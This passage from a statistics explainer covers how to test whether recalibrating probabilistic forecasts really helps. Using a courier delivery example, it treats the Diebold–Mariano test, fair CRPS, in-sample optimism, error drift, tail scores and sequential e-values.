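1. Fit the recalibration map on the earlier part of the record.
2. Score the baseline and the recalibrated forecast on the same later cases.
3. For each case, subtract the recalibrated forecast's score from the baseline's. With the CRPS, a positive difference means that recalibration helped.
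4. Report the mean difference with an interval.

If the forecaster will refit the map regularly in practice, the test should do the same, using only outcomes known at the time. Lakatos, for example, refits EMOS for each test day using data from a fixed number of preceding days.

Pairing the scores greatly reduces the noise. In the delivery example, the expected gain in CRPS is 0.026 days, while the standard deviation of the CRPS across parcels is 0.53 days for the baseline and 0.58 for the recalibrated forecast. Both forecasts score badly on the same very late parcels, so the standard deviation of the difference is only 0.11. With about 75 parcels, the expected gain is twice its standard error. If the firm scored the two forecasts on separate parcels, it would need about 3,600 for each to get the same precision.

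### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Diebold and Mariano proposed the usual test in 1995. For n score differences with mean d̄, the statistic is

DM = √n × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j cases apart, and h is the number of steps ahead being forecast. Two forecasts issued a day apart, each for two days ahead, share one day of unforeseen events, so neighbouring differences tend to be alike and carry less information than independent ones. If the original and recalibrated forecasts are equally good, the statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

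Suppose the courier forecasts every day for parcels due two days later. It first averages the score differences over each day's parcels, since they share the same weather and traffic, as Lakatos does with weather stations. Over ten days the averages, in hundredths of a day, are

3, 5, 4, 1, −1, −2, 1, 4, 3, 2.

The mean is 2. The squared deviations from it add up to 46, so γ₀ = 4.6. The products of neighbouring deviations add up to 26, so γ₁ = 2.6. With h = 2, σ̂² = 4.6 + 5.2 = 9.8 and DM = √10 × 2/√9.8 = 2.02.

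Ten days are too few for the normal approximation. A common correction multiplies the statistic by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n), here 0.85, and compares it with a Student t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The verdict depends on the method:

| Method | Statistic | Value needed | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days treated as independent | 2.95 | 1.96 | 0.7 to 3.3 |
| Diebold–Mariano, h = 2 | 2.02 | 1.96 | 0.1 to 3.9 |
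| With small-sample correction | 1.71 | 2.26 | −0.6 to 4.6 |

Even the corrected test can find a difference too often when none exists. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead by two equally good forecasters. At a nominal 5% level, the original test found a difference 16% of the time and the corrected test 11%. *Fixed-smoothing* versions stayed close to 5%. They use more of the covariances and raise the value needed for significance to allow for the error in estimating σ̂.

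Shin and Schor also compared professional forecasts of US economic growth with a no-change forecast over 40 quarters. The original statistic was 2.79, which is clearly significant. One fixed-smoothing version gave 2.26, below the 2.64 required for significance by its formula. They recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the two disagree.

Negative covariances can also make σ̂² itself negative, in which case the test statistic can't be computed. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that this often happens when forecasting several steps ahead with few cases.

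A *block bootstrap* gives an interval without this formula. The analyst resamples whole blocks of neighbouring cases, recalculates the mean difference each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Roberts (2026) does this 500 times with calendar months as blocks in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*.

A significant result applies to the forecasts compared. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them. It also disputes the belief that holding back data is the best protection against overfitting when comparing models. The test suits the courier, which wants to know which of two issued forecasts to use, but the result does not establish that beta maps are better than empirical maps in general.

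### Gains on the data used for fitting

Rumack and colleagues' guarantee of a better logarithmic score covers only the cases used to fit the recalibration map, so an improvement on those cases is no evidence that recalibration works on other cases.

The illusory improvement from an empirical map can be calculated. Suppose every baseline forecast is the true distribution, and all of them have the same shape. An empirical map fitted to n independent cases turns each forecast into an ensemble of n values, one for each past error. When the firm scores this ensemble on the same n cases, each outcome equals one of the values, which lowers the expected CRPS by a fraction 1/n. On new cases, the ensemble is a random sample from the true distribution, and its expected CRPS is higher than the baseline's by the same fraction. With 50 past cases, an unnecessary correction therefore appears to improve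 the expected CRPS by 2% when scored on those cases, but makes it 2% worse on new ones.

IDR is optimal on the data it is fitted to, so Gneiting and colleagues call its score there a "slightly optimistic proxy" for its score on new cases. A test score is also too optimistic when an analyst tries several window lengths or amounts of smoothing and reports only the best result. These settings need to be chosen on a separate set of cases.

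### Gains from smoothing an ensemble

A small part of the CRPS gain in the UK temperature study came simply from replacing the ensemble's steps with a smooth curve. The size of this effect depends on the number of members. If the m members are independent draws X₁, …, Xₘ from a distribution F, the ensemble's expected CRPS exceeds that of F by

E|X − X′| / (2m).

The excess arises because the spread term averages over all m² pairs of members, including m pairs that compare a member with itself. Those zero distances make the spread term too small, so the score subtracts too little. For an ideal standard normal forecast, E|X − X′| is 1.128 and the CRPS of the full distribution is 0.564. The excess is 0.011 (2%) with 50 members and 0.056 (10%) with 10 members.

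The *fair CRPS* removes this excess by averaging only over pairs of different members:

fair CRPS = (1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

For the five simulated deliveries and an arrival on day 11.0, the average distance between two members rises from 0.864 to 1.08 days when it is calculated from only the 20 pairs of different members. The fair CRPS is therefore 1.04 − 0.54 = 0.50, compared with an ordinary score of 0.608.

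The fair score estimates how an ensemble with unlimited members would score, while the ordinary score measures the ensemble that users receive. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes an AI weather model, reports the ordinary score partly for this reason, and notes that the two scores differ little at around 50 members. The model's members also don't behave like independent draws from one distribution, which is the fair score's main condition.

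Some corrections themselves break that condition. Roberts tested a neural network that adjusts each member based on the others and was trained on nine-member temperature forecasts. With nine members, the corrected forecasts seemed significantly better by the fair CRPS two to six weeks ahead, even after removing the effect of simple bias corrections. With 100 members, they seemed worse than the originals. In training, the network had improved its score by spreading the members about 20% too widely relative to the actual errors. A second network, which corrected each member separately, gave similar results with nine and 100 members.

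Roberts also works through a simple case with a ten-member ensemble. A linear correction chosen to minimize the fair CRPS gets an expected score of 0.556, which is better than the true distribution's 0.564. With a proper score, no correction could have a better expected score than the true distribution.

Cutting both ensembles to the same size is another option, but the choice of members matters. *Improving sub-seasonal wind-speed forecasts in Europe with a non-linear model* (2024) compares a 10-member benchmark with a corrected ensemble of 200 members, reduced to 10 of its quantiles. Reducing an ideal normal forecast to ten evenly spaced quantiles raises its CRPS by less than 1%, whereas reducing it to ten random draws raises it by 10%. A comparison of this kind can therefore still favour the corrected forecast, even though both ensembles have the same size.

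A more direct check is to add a third forecast, made by smoothing the baseline ensemble without using any past outcomes. The recalibrated forecast's improvement over this smoothed baseline is the part of the gain due to past outcomes. The third forecast also helps with the logarithmic score, which has its own bias when the analyst fits a curve to a small ensemble. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a correction for this bias for normal distributions.

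### Wasserstein distances between samples

Two random samples from the same distribution almost never coincide, so the Wasserstein distance between them is positive. At a threshold x, the gap between the CDFs of two independent samples of size n averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(2F(x)(1 − F(x))/n). Its average absolute size is about 0.8 times that. Adding up over all thresholds gives

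expected W₁ ≈ (1.13/√n) × ∫ √(F(x)(1 − F(x))) dx.

For a standard normal distribution this is about 1.8/√n, which gives roughly 0.25 with 50 draws, 0.18 with 100 and 0.02 with 10,000. Recalibration moved the courier's forecast by 0.314 days. If the firm had estimated that distance from two random samples of 50, much of the result could have been noise. Halving the noise takes four times as many draws. It takes even more when the tails are very heavy, as in a Student t distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which the integral is infinite.

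The analyst can often avoid the noise. When both CDFs are known, the distance can be calculated exactly. When a correction moves each member of an ensemble, a correction that changes nothing gives a distance of zero. Van Belle and colleagues estimated their distances from 10,000 draws per forecast, so the noise was tiny compared with distances of 1 to 6 units.

For two independent samples, a *permutation check* shows how large a distance chance alone produces:

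1. Calculate W₁ between the two samples.
2. Pool all the values, deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate W₁ between the groups.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, say 999.
4. Count how many of these distances are at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000. The result is the p-value.

The two five-member delivery ensembles from the Wasserstein section were 0.32 days apart. If the courier had drawn them independently, this distance would be no evidence of a difference. Random regroupings of the ten values into two sets of five are 0.62 days apart on average and always at least 0.32 days apart, so the p-value is 1.

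The distance between PIT values and the uniform distribution has the same problem. With 100 independent cases, the measured distance averages about 0.03 even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, while the true distance for the courier's badly shaped baseline was only 0.077. A reported calibration error is therefore hard to interpret without the number of cases.

### How much past data a map needs

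A recalibration map improves the forecast only if it corrects more error than estimating the map introduces. For the courier, the true map would lower the CRPS by 0.026 days, but estimating an empirical map from n past deliveries adds an expected 0.5/n days. The two amounts are equal at about 19 deliveries. With 100 deliveries, the firm can expect about four fifths of the possible gain.

A smaller fault takes more data to correct. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1.25 when the true value is 1, recalibration could lower the CRPS by at most 0.008. Estimating an empirical map from n cases raises it by 0.564/n, so the map needs about 70 cases to break even.

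The logarithmic score penalizes flexibility more heavily. Fitting k adjustable numbers to n independent cases lowers the expected score on new cases by roughly k/(2n) nats. The possible gain for the same forecaster is 0.043 nats. A two-parameter map that could represent the correction would need about 23 cases for the gain to offset the loss from fitting. A map drawn from a 20-bar histogram has 19 free heights and would need about 220 cases, or more if some bars are empty.

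Real records need to be longer because neighbouring cases are not independent. Many of the 150 to 300 PIT values that the influenza models needed, for example, came from different regions in the same week. The narrowest seasonal windows hurt the empirical map but hardly affected the beta map.

Pooling data from many stations can replace a long history. For temperature, Lakatos fitted one set of EMOS coefficients to all 69 training stations using only the previous 30 days. Fitting separate coefficients for each station used 450 days, and the neural networks used 3,283 days, or about nine years.

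### When the errors drift

A longer record is not always better, because the forecaster's errors can change. Suppose the courier's bias wanders by a random step with standard deviation τ each day, and its daily errors vary around that bias with a standard deviation of 1 day. Subtracting the average of the last n errors leaves a squared bias of about

1/n + τ²n/3.

The first term comes from chance and falls as n grows, while the second comes from using outdated errors and rises. The best window is n = √3/τ, or about 35 days when τ is 0.05. The typical remaining bias is then 0.24 days, compared with 0.61 days for a 450-day window. Without drift, the 450-day window would leave a bias of 0.05 days.

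Roberts may have found such an effect in the temperature forecasts. The network that treats each member separately was trained on forecasts for 1959 to 2017 and corrected those for 2018 to 2023. Apart from the bias correction, it made forecasts for the first week slightly worse, which Roberts attributes to overfitting combined with changes in the forecasts' errors over the decades.

Splitting the record at random can hide drift, because the map is then fitted to cases from both before and after each test case. Testing only on later cases avoids this, but averaging the results can still hide drift. If recalibration improved the forecasts for six months and then worsened them for six months, the mean difference in score could be zero. Plotting the running total of the differences shows when the change happened.

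### Tail scores with few informative cases

When a score concerns a tail, the number of useful cases can be far smaller than the number of forecasts. The courier's 99% quantile is 2.33 days late in the baseline and 3.61 in the recalibrated forecast. For any parcel less than 2.33 days late, the baseline's quantile is closer to the outcome, so its quantile loss is lower by the same 0.026 days. Only the 3.6% of parcels that arrive later can show that the baseline understates the risk.

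There is a 16% chance that none of 50 independent parcels arrives that late. If none does, all 50 differences favour the baseline by the same amount. Their variance is then zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is infinite in favour of the worse forecast.

Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves that this is a general problem and concludes that the effective sample size is the number of outcomes beyond the forecast quantiles. A 250-day test of 97.5% quantiles contains about six such outcomes. In tests of this kind on seven stock indices, 18.4% of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious model. The usual small-sample corrections do not solve the problem, but one form of bootstrap largely does.

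### Checking the results more than once

The courier may want to check the scores every month and stop as soon as recalibration looks better. Ordinary tests produce too many false alarms when used this way, because each extra check is another chance for one. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 cases. When they added checks after 150, 300 and 450 cases, a t-test at the 5% level showed a significant difference 12% of the time.

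They propose *e-values*, which work like the winnings from a bet. Suppose the courier wants to know whether recalibration improves the forecast probability that a parcel will be more than two days late. The baseline gives p = 0.023 and the recalibrated forecast q = 0.050. By the Brier score, the two are equally good if the true probability is halfway between them, κ = 0.036. The firm starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it after each parcel by

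- q/κ = 1.37 if the parcel is more than two days late;
- (1 − q)/(1 − κ) = 0.986 if it is not.

If the baseline is at least as good, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. So the firm can check after every parcel and stop when the capital reaches 20, if it knows each outcome before the next forecast. If the recalibrated probability is correct, reaching 20 would typically take about 1,300 parcels. For forecasts further ahead, Henzi and Ziegel combine several such bets, which makes differences harder to detect.

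Even the simplest e-values need more evidence than a fixed-length test. Henzi and Ziegel compared two ways of post-processing rain forecasts, fitted on half the record and tested on the other half. For forecasts five days ahead at Brussels, the Diebold–Mariano p-value for the better method was 0.0002, but the e-value was 17, just below the threshold of 20. Across all airports and lead times, the p-values and e-values led to largely the same conclusions. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021) developed e-values for checking whether PIT values are uniform in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*.

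Henzi and Ziegel test the hypothesis that one forecaster is at least as good as the other every time. Rejecting it could mean only that the other is better some of the time, such as on Sundays. Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, instead estimate the average difference so far, using a *confidence sequence*. This is a series of intervals, one after each case, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average up to that case. They compared two sources of win probabilities for 25,165 baseball games, the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas betting odds. From about the 10,000th game, the intervals indicated that the betting odds were better on average.

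Their main method requires scores with a known limit, and the CRPS has no limit when outcomes are unlimited. Coelho's confidence sequence requires only that a range for each score difference be known before the outcome. Twice the W₁ distance between the two forecasts is such a range, so the courier could monitor the CRPS gain after every parcel without assuming anything about how late a parcel can be.
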